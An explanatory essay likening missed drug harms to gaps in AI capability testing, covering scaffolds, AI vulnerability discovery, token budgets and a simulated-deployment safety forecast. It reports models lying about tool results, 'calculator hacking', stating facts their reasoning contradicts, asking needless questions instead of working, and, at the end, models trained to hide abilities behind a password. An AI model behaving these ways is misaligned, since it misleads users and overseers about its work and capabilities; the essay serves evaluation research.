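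Developers could supply some of that material by buying private photographs and drafts and letting the scientist invent tasks around them. That would widen the search considerably, but someone would still have to guess which kinds of private material were worth collecting. Before 1968, a maker of flu drugs probably wouldn't have thought to collect data on how people with Parkinson's disease walk.

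## People, combinations and tools that the tests left out

A drug trial can measure the right outcome in thousands of people and still miss an effect if its protocol excludes the people who would show it. Protocols often exclude very old people, pregnant women, people with liver or kidney disease and anyone taking certain other medicines.

Investigators have good reasons for these rules. They don't want to expose a fetus to a drug they know little about. An 85-year-old with heart failure and nine other prescriptions may well fall ill during the trial regardless of the drug, which makes the drug's effects harder to see. But once the drug is on sale, that 85-year-old may be more typical of the people who take it than anyone in the trial was.

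The same dose can have very different effects in patients whom the trials left out. The liver and kidneys clear most drugs from the body, and if either works poorly, the drug builds up in the blood. Other medicines can cause the same build-up by blocking the enzymes that break the drug down. In pregnancy, a drug that suits the mother may reach the fetus while its organs are forming. Doctors often learn of these effects only after approval, when somebody reports an unusual case or researchers compare the records of many patients.

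Combinations are especially hard to cover. A thousand medicines can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Companies can test only a few of these, so they have to predict which ones might be dangerous.

### Terfenadine and ketoconazole

Doctors widely prescribed the allergy drug terfenadine (Seldane) because it didn't make people drowsy. In autumn 1989, a 39-year-old woman came to a hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, after two days of fainting and light-headedness. Ten days earlier she had started taking terfenadine and an antibiotic for sinusitis. On the eighth day she noticed symptoms of a yeast infection, so she stopped the antibiotic and began treating herself with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug.

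The hospital's doctors diagnosed her with torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Heart cells have to reset electrically after each beat, and the QT interval on an electrocardiogram includes the time this takes. Corrected for heart rate, the interval is normally below about 460 milliseconds in women. Hers was 655, according to the FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*.

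An enzyme called CYP3A4 normally converts almost all of a dose of terfenadine into another compound, fexofenadine, before it reaches the heart. Fexofenadine relieves the allergy, as the FDA later explained. Unconverted terfenadine blocks a potassium channel that heart cells need in order to reset, but fexofenadine does not. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme, so although the woman was taking a normal dose of terfenadine, far more of it than usual was reaching her heart unconverted. The manufacturer ran laboratory tests and found high levels of unconverted terfenadine, which such tests normally can't detect.

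A trial of 100,000 hay fever patients who took only terfenadine could have revealed little about this danger. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers predict human doses, points out that both animals and people break the drug down efficiently when they take it alone. Companies also did not yet routinely test new drugs for effects on the QT interval. According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors mainly expected torsades de pointes from certain heart drugs. They learned from the Bethesda case that apparently harmless medicines for other conditions could cause it too, and the first regulatory document on testing for this appeared in 1997.

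Doctors had already reported heart problems in people who took an overdose of terfenadine, and ketoconazole in effect turned a normal dose into an overdose. Anyone who put these two facts together could have predicted the danger, but the connection only became obvious with the woman's case.

The FDA estimated the average risk at 0.3 cases of torsades de pointes per million prescriptions, based on 11 American cases, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The true rate must have been higher, because most drug reactions go unreported. Even a corrected average would mislead, because the risk was close to zero for most users and far above average for a few. Of the 25 cases of a prolonged QT interval or a similar rhythm disturbance that the manufacturer knew of worldwide, eight followed an overdose, six involved ketoconazole or a related group of antibiotics, and six were in people with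 liver disease.

The manufacturer wrote to doctors about the dangerous combinations in August 1990. In July 1992, according to the FDA (1992), it sent 600,000 messages with a new boxed warning that forbade the use of terfenadine with ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin, or in people with serious liver disease. The agency noted that almost all the patients with serious rhythm disturbances had at least one identifiable risk factor, so doctors could in principle prescribe the drug safely by checking for these factors first.

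The drug stayed on sale for more than five years after that. In July 1996 the FDA approved fexofenadine itself as a medicine, under the name Allegra. Terfenadine was no more dangerous than it had been in 1992, but patients could now get the same benefit without the danger. The FDA concluded that terfenadine's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in January 1997 it proposed removing the drug. After the FDA approved a second fexofenadine product that December, the manufacturer announced plans to stop selling terfenadine, according to the FDA (1998). The agency published its formal decision in October 1998 in *Terfenadine; Withdrawal of Approval of Two New Drug Applications* (1998).

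### Physicians working with GPT-4

An AI model's performance also depends on what people combine it with. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes a trained model from the product a company builds around it, which adds standing instructions, tools, filters and stored information. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two products. Two trials of medical diagnosis show that the person using the model also affects the results.

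In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt from the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so the model could evidently do much more than the physicians using it got out of it.

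Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how clinicians worked with a customised GPT system. The clinician and the system each assessed the case independently, and the system then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who received the system's opinion first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and a comparison group with ordinary resources scored 75%.

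The two trials used different participants and software, so the new procedure may not explain the whole improvement. Written cases are also easier than real patients in some ways, because someone has already selected the relevant facts. Still, the comparison groups scored almost the same in both trials, and a tester who ran only the first trial would have badly underestimated how much such a system can help physicians.

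### Older models and the flaws Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model too good at breaking into computers for general release. The company said Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software and could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Security experts soon argued about whether older or smaller models could have found these flaws too. If so, those models had a latent capability that nobody had thought to use on that code.

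Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All eight found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another came close, and one classified the code as robust.

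Critics objected that AISLE had given the models the relevant code. A large program may have hundreds of thousands of files, and choosing where to look can be most of the work. AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also hinted at what to consider. Fort concedes that the results are an upper bound on how well these models would do if they had to search a whole program by themselves. But he argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way before the model assessed the code.

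When a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this test three times on each of six models, and they correctly classified the code as safe in only 6 of 18 attempts. Three of the models wrongly reported a flaw every time. Because those three gave the same verdict with or without the flaw, their perfect record on the original code is weaker evidence of ability than it first appears, although they did describe the original flaw fairly accurately.

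Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, removed most of the help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including recent flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and no attempt produced a complete, correct answer. The models did much better when Semgrep repeated the test with only the relevant function, a self-contained block of code within the file.

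| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The relevant code, background and hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep, one function | The relevant code | All 3 flagship models found it every time, but never gave the full explanation | 4 of 5 models found at least part of it in nearly every attempt |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file containing the flaw | 1 model named it as its main finding, in 2 of 8 attempts | 1 model named it as its main finding, in 1 of 8 attempts |

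Semgrep's conclusion that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints" is somewhat stronger than its results support. The flagship models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time they were given the right function, and a scaffold could supply that function. Semgrep recommends using ordinary software to pick out suspicious places before the model reads them, which is close to Fort's position. AISLE later reported that it had found the FreeBSD flaw again using cheap models and a scaffold that narrowed the search automatically. It did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

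The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding flaws from writing exploits, which people in the debate had often confused. To compare models at writing exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the sceptics had relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos, which was only about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The British government's AISI also found a clear improvement over previous models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

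It was much less clear that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and people who search harder will usually find more with any model. A fair comparison would require giving an older model the same budget and code.

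The maintainers of curl, a thoroughly checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that older systems had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. However, AISLE says its own system later found six more flaws in curl that Mythos and the earlier scanners had missed.

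Epoch AI judges that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical advantage of Mythos was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still save people a great deal of work. The sceptics were probably right that much of the ability to find flaws already existed, at least when a scaffold helped with the search, but the evidence does little to support them on writing exploits.

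### Whether an ability belongs to the model or the system

Fort argues that the advantage in AI security is "the system, not the model". Terfenadine raises a similar question about whether an effect belongs to a drug or to the conditions in which it is taken. Its effect on the heart usually appeared only with a second drug, an overdose or a diseased liver. But terfenadine itself caused the effect by blocking the potassium channel, and the other conditions only allowed enough of it to reach the heart.

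It is harder to tell which part of a software system produced a result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes an experiment with a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers built a system around it that included rules for spotting suspicious code, a handmade collection of exploits and a tool that detects memory errors when a program runs. The system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the handmade parts, the model could not make the program crash through any of the nine flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

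The collection of exploits contained much of the expertise, so the success was due largely to the people who wrote it and doesn't show that the model had a latent ability to find all nine. A scaffold that only lets a model open files, run programs and check its own answers is different, because the model still has to work out what to look for. Many real scaffolds provide some expertise as well as basic tools like these, so there is no simple answer to whether the ability was the model's own.

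Testers can replace the model and keep the scaffold to see how much the model contributes, or change the scaffold and keep the model to see how much the result depends on the software. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites an analysis in which the same model completed from 20% to 80% of the tasks on a benchmark, depending on which publicly available scaffold it used.

Withholding a model may do a lot to keep an ability from attackers if the model contributes something that no other model can replace, but it will not work if most of the ability comes from a scaffold that anyone can build around many different models. The evidence from 2026 suggests that finding flaws depends more on the scaffold, while writing the most difficult exploits depends more on the particular model.

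### Simulating a release with old conversations

Testers can't recruit every kind of user or build every scaffold, but a developer whose models are already in use has records of what people ask for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. The method has five steps.

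1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model that is already public. They remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers settle on a list of categories and a fixed way of grading each one. The share of simulated replies that fall into a category is their forecast for real use.
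5. After the release, they grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

This avoids guessing what users will ask. It also produces a numerical prediction that can turn out to be wrong, which few pre-release tests do. Because the conversations are real, the model is much less likely to detect that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of four models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, such as hateful content, encouraging delusions and lying about the results of a web search. The researchers improved their method and revised their forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, after its release but before looking at how it had behaved in real use.

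The simulation was compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremist content, which the prompts never elicited from any of the models, so they could not show a change. Including the smaller changes narrows the gap to 20 correct predictions out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts.

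The simulation did less well against the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
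|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning says are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted the wrong direction of change for untrue facts, and its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

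In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. They later found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and they already knew what to look for. A method that can discover a behaviour may still be very poor at predicting how common it will become, as the later forecast shows.

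### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast could fail because people had started asking for different things, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model was actually used. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write simulated replies to its own users' conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the simulated replies and the real ones had to come from the simulated conditions. They then measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in the old conversations with those in the new ones.

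The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. If the researchers had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They think the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. A difference in the surrounding software was therefore enough to make a forecast inaccurate, even though the model and the users' requests were realistic.

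Tools are a harder problem. A model working as a programmer may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on the files and services available at that moment. The researchers can't let an unreleased model work on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict. Instead, they had another model invent a plausible result for each command. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, examples of past results and permission to look things up online without changing anything. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

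Like a drug trial, the simulation excludes some users and conversations. The main study left out business customers, people who reach the model through their own software, users who don't share their data for improving models, and every conversation with an attached file. A behaviour that occurs mainly when a company connects the model to its own databases would not appear in such a sample. The sample can also miss very rare behaviours, although methods for forecasting them might help.

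Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than chance, but WildChat was much less useful than recent private data.

These forecasts all concern propensities, such as how often a model will lie in ordinary use, rather than capabilities. A developer could adapt the method by grading the new replies for success at tasks that the old model failed. That would be a good way to notice improvement at things people already ask for.

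The simulation would be less good at revealing an ability that nobody expects. People learn what a model is bad at and stop asking for it, so conversations with the old model contain few requests that only the new one could fulfil. Few users are as persistent as Kelsey Piper, who repeated her authorship test on every new model. The simulation also generates only one reply at a time, so an ability that emerges over a week of work with a new scaffold would hardly show. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results will hold when a new model has a quite different kind of ability, or has tools that the old one lacked.

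## Tests that were too short or too weak

A trial can enrol the right patients and measure the right outcome but end before the effect appears. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the median pivotal trial lasted 24 weeks. Some harms take longer to develop, in one case a generation.

### Diethylstilbestrol and the daughters of the women who took it

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), developed in 1938, was the first synthetic oestrogen. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the FDA approved it for human use in 1941 and for preventing miscarriage in 1947. Advertisements recommended it for every pregnancy. One estimate is that 4.8 million American women took it while pregnant, though White, Weir and colleagues give a range of 2 to 4 million in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (2022).

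The drug did not prevent miscarriages. William Dieckmann, an obstetrician in Chicago, tested it in a randomised trial and reported in 1953 that it had no benefit. Other trials from the early 1950s had the same result. Doctors prescribed it less after that but did not stop.

In 1966 doctors began to see a few teenage girls and young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix that they knew only from much older patients. Arthur Herbst and Robert Scully, at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, collected the cases and interviewed the patients' mothers. One mother mentioned that she had taken DES during the pregnancy and wondered whether it was connected to the cancer. The doctors then asked the other mothers about the drug. In April 1971 they reported on eight patients aged 15 to 22. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES, compared with at most one of 32 mothers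 in a control group. The FDA then warned against giving the drug to pregnant women, a use it had approved 24 years earlier.

Dieckmann's trial could not have shown this in 1953, when the daughters were small children. But researchers traced many of them from 1975 onwards, so we can work out what a longer trial would have found. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) reports that they reached 338 of the daughters whose mothers had taken DES. That was 83% of those born alive, so there must have been about 407 in all. The paper puts an exposed daughter's risk of the cancer at about 0.1%. At that risk, the chance of no case among 407 daughters is 0.999⁴⁰⁷, or about 67%, so Dieckmann would probably have seen none even if he had followed every daughter for 25 years. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 3,000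 exposed daughters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

One or two cases would at least have been alarming, because the cancer is so rare in young women. Hoover and colleagues combined Dieckmann's families with two other groups and counted four cases among 4,652 exposed women, compared with the 0.1 expected from national rates.

Other harms were also much more common than the cancer. By the age of 45, 33% of the exposed women had spent at least a year trying and failing to conceive, compared with 16% of the unexposed. Among those who had been pregnant, 16% had lost a pregnancy in the second trimester, compared with 2%. Dieckmann's trial had several hundred daughters in each group, enough to show differences this large. The trial was too short and too small to detect the cancer, but it could have detected the infertility if somebody had contacted the daughters again when they were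 about 30.

Researchers are still following women whose mothers took DES while pregnant with them. White and colleagues used cancer registries to look for clear-cell adenocarcinoma in American women born from 1947 through 1971, when doctors most often prescribed DES in pregnancy. They found 112 cases at ages 60 to 64, compared with 62 expected from the rates in older generations. This is weak evidence that the risk persists into old age, because they knew the women's birth years but not which women had been exposed to DES, and most had not been. A study would have needed more than 60 years of follow-up to get any evidence about the risk at those ages.

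### Fenfluramine and heart valves

In 1973 the FDA approved the appetite suppressant fenfluramine for use on its own for a few weeks. By the mid-1990s many doctors were prescribing it off-label for much longer, in a combination with another appetite suppressant, phentermine, known as fen-phen. In 1996 the FDA approved a close relative, dexfenfluramine, for longer treatment, but noted that trials had not established its safety beyond one year.

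On 8 July 1997 doctors reported damaged heart valves in 24 women who had taken fen-phen. The women had taken it for an average of 11 months, and five needed new valves, according to *Fenfluramine*, a review of the drug's later use in epilepsy. The damage looked like that caused by certain tumours that release serotonin, a chemical messenger. Fenfluramine also affects serotonin, so it could plausibly have caused the damage.

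The FDA wrote to 700,000 doctors and institutions asking for similar cases. According to the CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997), the FDA had 144 reports by the end of September, of which 113 met its definition of valve disease. Half of those 113 patients had taken the drugs for nine months or more. Twenty-seven had needed surgery, and three of them had died.

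*Valve Disease and Diet Pills* pointed out that the first report could not show how common the damage was. The FDA therefore relied on heart ultrasounds from five groups of patients who had taken the drugs and had no obvious heart trouble. About a third of these patients had leaking valves, compared with 5% or less of the general population. The manufacturers withdrew both drugs on 15 September, ten weeks after the first public report.

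Detecting an effect this common does not require a large trial. At those rates, with 100 patients in each group, investigators would have expected about 33 patients with leaking valves in one group and at most 5 in the other. It is less certain how long the trial would have had to last. Leaking valves were found in 35% of patients treated for at least six months, 22% of those treated for three to five months, and 22% of those treated for less than three. But each of the two shorter-treatment groups had only 23 patients, and some of them may have taken the drugs before coming to the clinic.

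Dahl, Allen and colleagues (2008), in *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, scanned a much larger group of 5,743 users. They found leaking valves in about 20% of the women and 12% of the men, and longer use strongly predicted a leak. These rates were lower than those in the 1997 surveys, which suggests that the surveys overstated the problem somewhat or that some valves had recovered by the time of the scan. Either way, a trial of six months to a year would probably have revealed the harm if the investigators had used ultrasound. Doctors could hear a murmur with a stethoscope in only 17% of the affected patients, so a long trial that relied on ordinary check-ups might have missed most of the damage.

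The discovery did not immediately end the use of similar drugs elsewhere. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* notes that benfluorex, a diabetes medicine derived from fenfluramine, stayed on sale in France, Portugal and Cyprus until 2009.

### An early end to a test of an AI model

A language model stays the same unless its developer changes it, so running it for longer before release would not reveal the kind of delayed effect that some drugs have, such as a disease that appears after 20 years. But a model does need enough tokens to finish a long task, because it uses them to read files, try commands and correct its mistakes. Testers set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. If the model reaches the cap, they record a failure, even if it was about to succeed.

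Until late 2025, token limits seldom mattered much, because most models got stuck long before they reached them. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and the company Irregular had given models private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. When a model's working memory filled up, a tool condensed the earlier part of the record so the model could continue.

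The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after their token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks. The exact percentage means little, because a later technical paper on the same kind of test used 71 tasks, and 8% of 71 is about six. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and models released from November 2025 onwards gained more than older ones.

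Ordinary attackers could also afford to get these results. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The models therefore had a latent capability to do these tasks.

Testers still have to stop somewhere. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for somebody who wants good value, but it may be too low for a safety test, because an attacker who badly wants one success will spend more.

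### Time horizons

Researchers often summarise a model's ability to work by itself as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. A task's length is measured by how long a human expert would take to do it. To estimate the horizon, researchers find or estimate the human time for each task, run the model on all of them and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses the chosen probability, for example 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this method for software tasks, and AISI uses a similar one for hacking.

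AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the institute expected the model to succeed on four out of five hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resembled the tasks in the test. The model itself might take more or less time.

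AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap to compare new models with old ones, but warned that the cap understated what models could do. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14, and that of one other recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Progress over the previous year also looked faster, with a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

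The figure of 14 hours is very rough. In May, the longest task in AISI's hacking tests took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the figure extrapolates beyond anything it tested. The human times for more than half of the tasks were also experts' guesses rather than measurements. METR has had similar trouble as models solve nearly all of its tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even a 20% error is small compared with a sevenfold difference, so the budget clearly mattered a great deal.

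A cap on tokens affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. AISI found that longer tasks needed more tokens in both its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, even when it counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Its rule of thumb is that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These figures are only a loose guide, since they rise much faster than the human times. But they explain why no model succeeded at one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, when limited to less than 30 million tokens.

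Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against reading too much into this pattern. A model may need 30 million tokens simply because the job is long, just as a person needs longer to write a book than a letter. That is different from using more and more computation on a short problem until the model solves it. The distinction matters for predicting what extra computation can achieve, but in both cases a tester who allows too little computation will miss the ability.

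### Where a larger budget does not help

Large budgets may help more on AISI's hacking tasks than on most others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind AISI's July article, also tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks from other fields. The table shows how much the models' average scores rose when the researchers exceeded the largest budget people usually use.

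| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
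| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest counterexample. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the researchers allowed them more than 600 times as many. According to AISI, extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. A model trying to break into a computer can check whether it got in, but one advising a patient gets no such signal, so it has little basis for replacing a mediocre answer with a better one.

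The small gains on the two software benchmarks have a different cause: testers already use large budgets for them. AISI started from 1 million tokens instead and found that going to 10 million raised performance on software engineering by about 25%. Both figures are correct, but seeing only one would give a reader the wrong idea of how much the budget matters.

The two large gains also call for some caution. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this study, and the gain varied widely between models. More importantly, the researchers let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who does not know the answer would have to choose one of the model's submissions, and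 might choose wrongly.

METR found less benefit from larger budgets. For *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 software tasks with a budget of 8 million tokens and then with 32 million, and the estimated time horizon barely changed. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings about hacking apply to all software engineering.

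Too much computation may even do harm. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that models working on general tasks reached a plateau, after which further work often made them unstable and their results worse. Making several separate attempts raised the chance that one was right, but the models were not good at recognising which one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that results on four benchmarks improved steadily from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though with diminishing gains. Beyond a certain point, starting afresh several times was more efficient than continuing a single attempt.

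Apparent plateaus in performance sometimes disappear, perhaps because models can start afresh. METR's researchers expected models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by joelbkr, reports that overall performance didn't level off as they had expected. A single attempt did level off, but a simple scaffold could run many attempts in sequence and keep the best. This worked because RE-Bench shows the model its score during the task. The post concludes that METR doesn't yet know which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

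The evidence therefore suggests that tests with small budgets miss abilities mainly in long tasks where success is easy to recognise. Unfortunately, these include hacking. In tasks such as medical advice, a model that fails with a modest budget will probably fail with a huge one too, unless somebody finds a better way to use the model.

Many published tests have more basic weaknesses than small token budgets. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21% reported in the full text whether the researchers had switched it on.

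### Techniques invented after release

Testers who buy more tokens still cannot use a technique that nobody has invented. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much the main kinds of elicitation technique had improved existing models.

These techniques improve different benchmarks by different amounts, and nobody can say whether 10 points in mathematics is worth more than 10 points in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and a new technique then raises its score. Let C′ be the amount of training computation that the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is:

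C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much, on that benchmark, as training with five times as much computation.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and teaching it to use the tools added only about 0.1% to that. With the tools, it outperformed GPT-3 on tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and questions about dates. GPT-3 had no tools, but its training had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The calculation is:

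3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21

The small model outperformed GPT-3, so Davidson and colleagues recorded the gain as more than 20. The same model had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement on translation, which corresponds to a gain of 1.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two models came from different developers who trained them on different data, and because a calculator does part of the mathematics. Davidson and colleagues based all their estimates on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single one. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to show it at its best. Still, most of the gains they could calculate were above 5 and some were above 20, while any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Gains this large made it hard to argue in 2023 that a model's abilities at release were close to its limit.

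Developers now build many of these techniques into training by teaching models to use tools and to reason step by step. A new model therefore already has much of the benefit when testers first see it, and later inventions may add less. METR's comparison of scaffolds is consistent with this. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with simple general-purpose scaffolds and then with Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds built and refined by the models' own developers. Neither specialised scaffold was clearly better than the simple ones. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%.

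METR tested two models on software tasks, and the specialised scaffolds are designed for people who check the work as it proceeds. Scaffolds still made a large difference to finding software flaws in 2026. But METR's result is a reason not to assume that a gain of 5 or 20 from the models of 2023 is still available.

More recently, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much during use to do equally well. Performance eventually levelled off in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given amount of computation during use. Giving an old model far more computation during use can therefore make up for only some of its disadvantage.

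### Abilities hidden on purpose

None of these studies shows how often testers miss an ability altogether. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know everything a model can do, which is what the tests are meant to find out. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

Researchers trained language models to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. They measured each model's real ability with the password, then tried to recover that ability without it. Any remaining gap in performance was the ability that the recovery method had missed. The researchers hid abilities in two ways. The first was ordinary training to give poor answers when the password was absent. The second, circuit-breaking, disrupted the internal calculations that lead to a good answer and was meant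 to be harder to undo.

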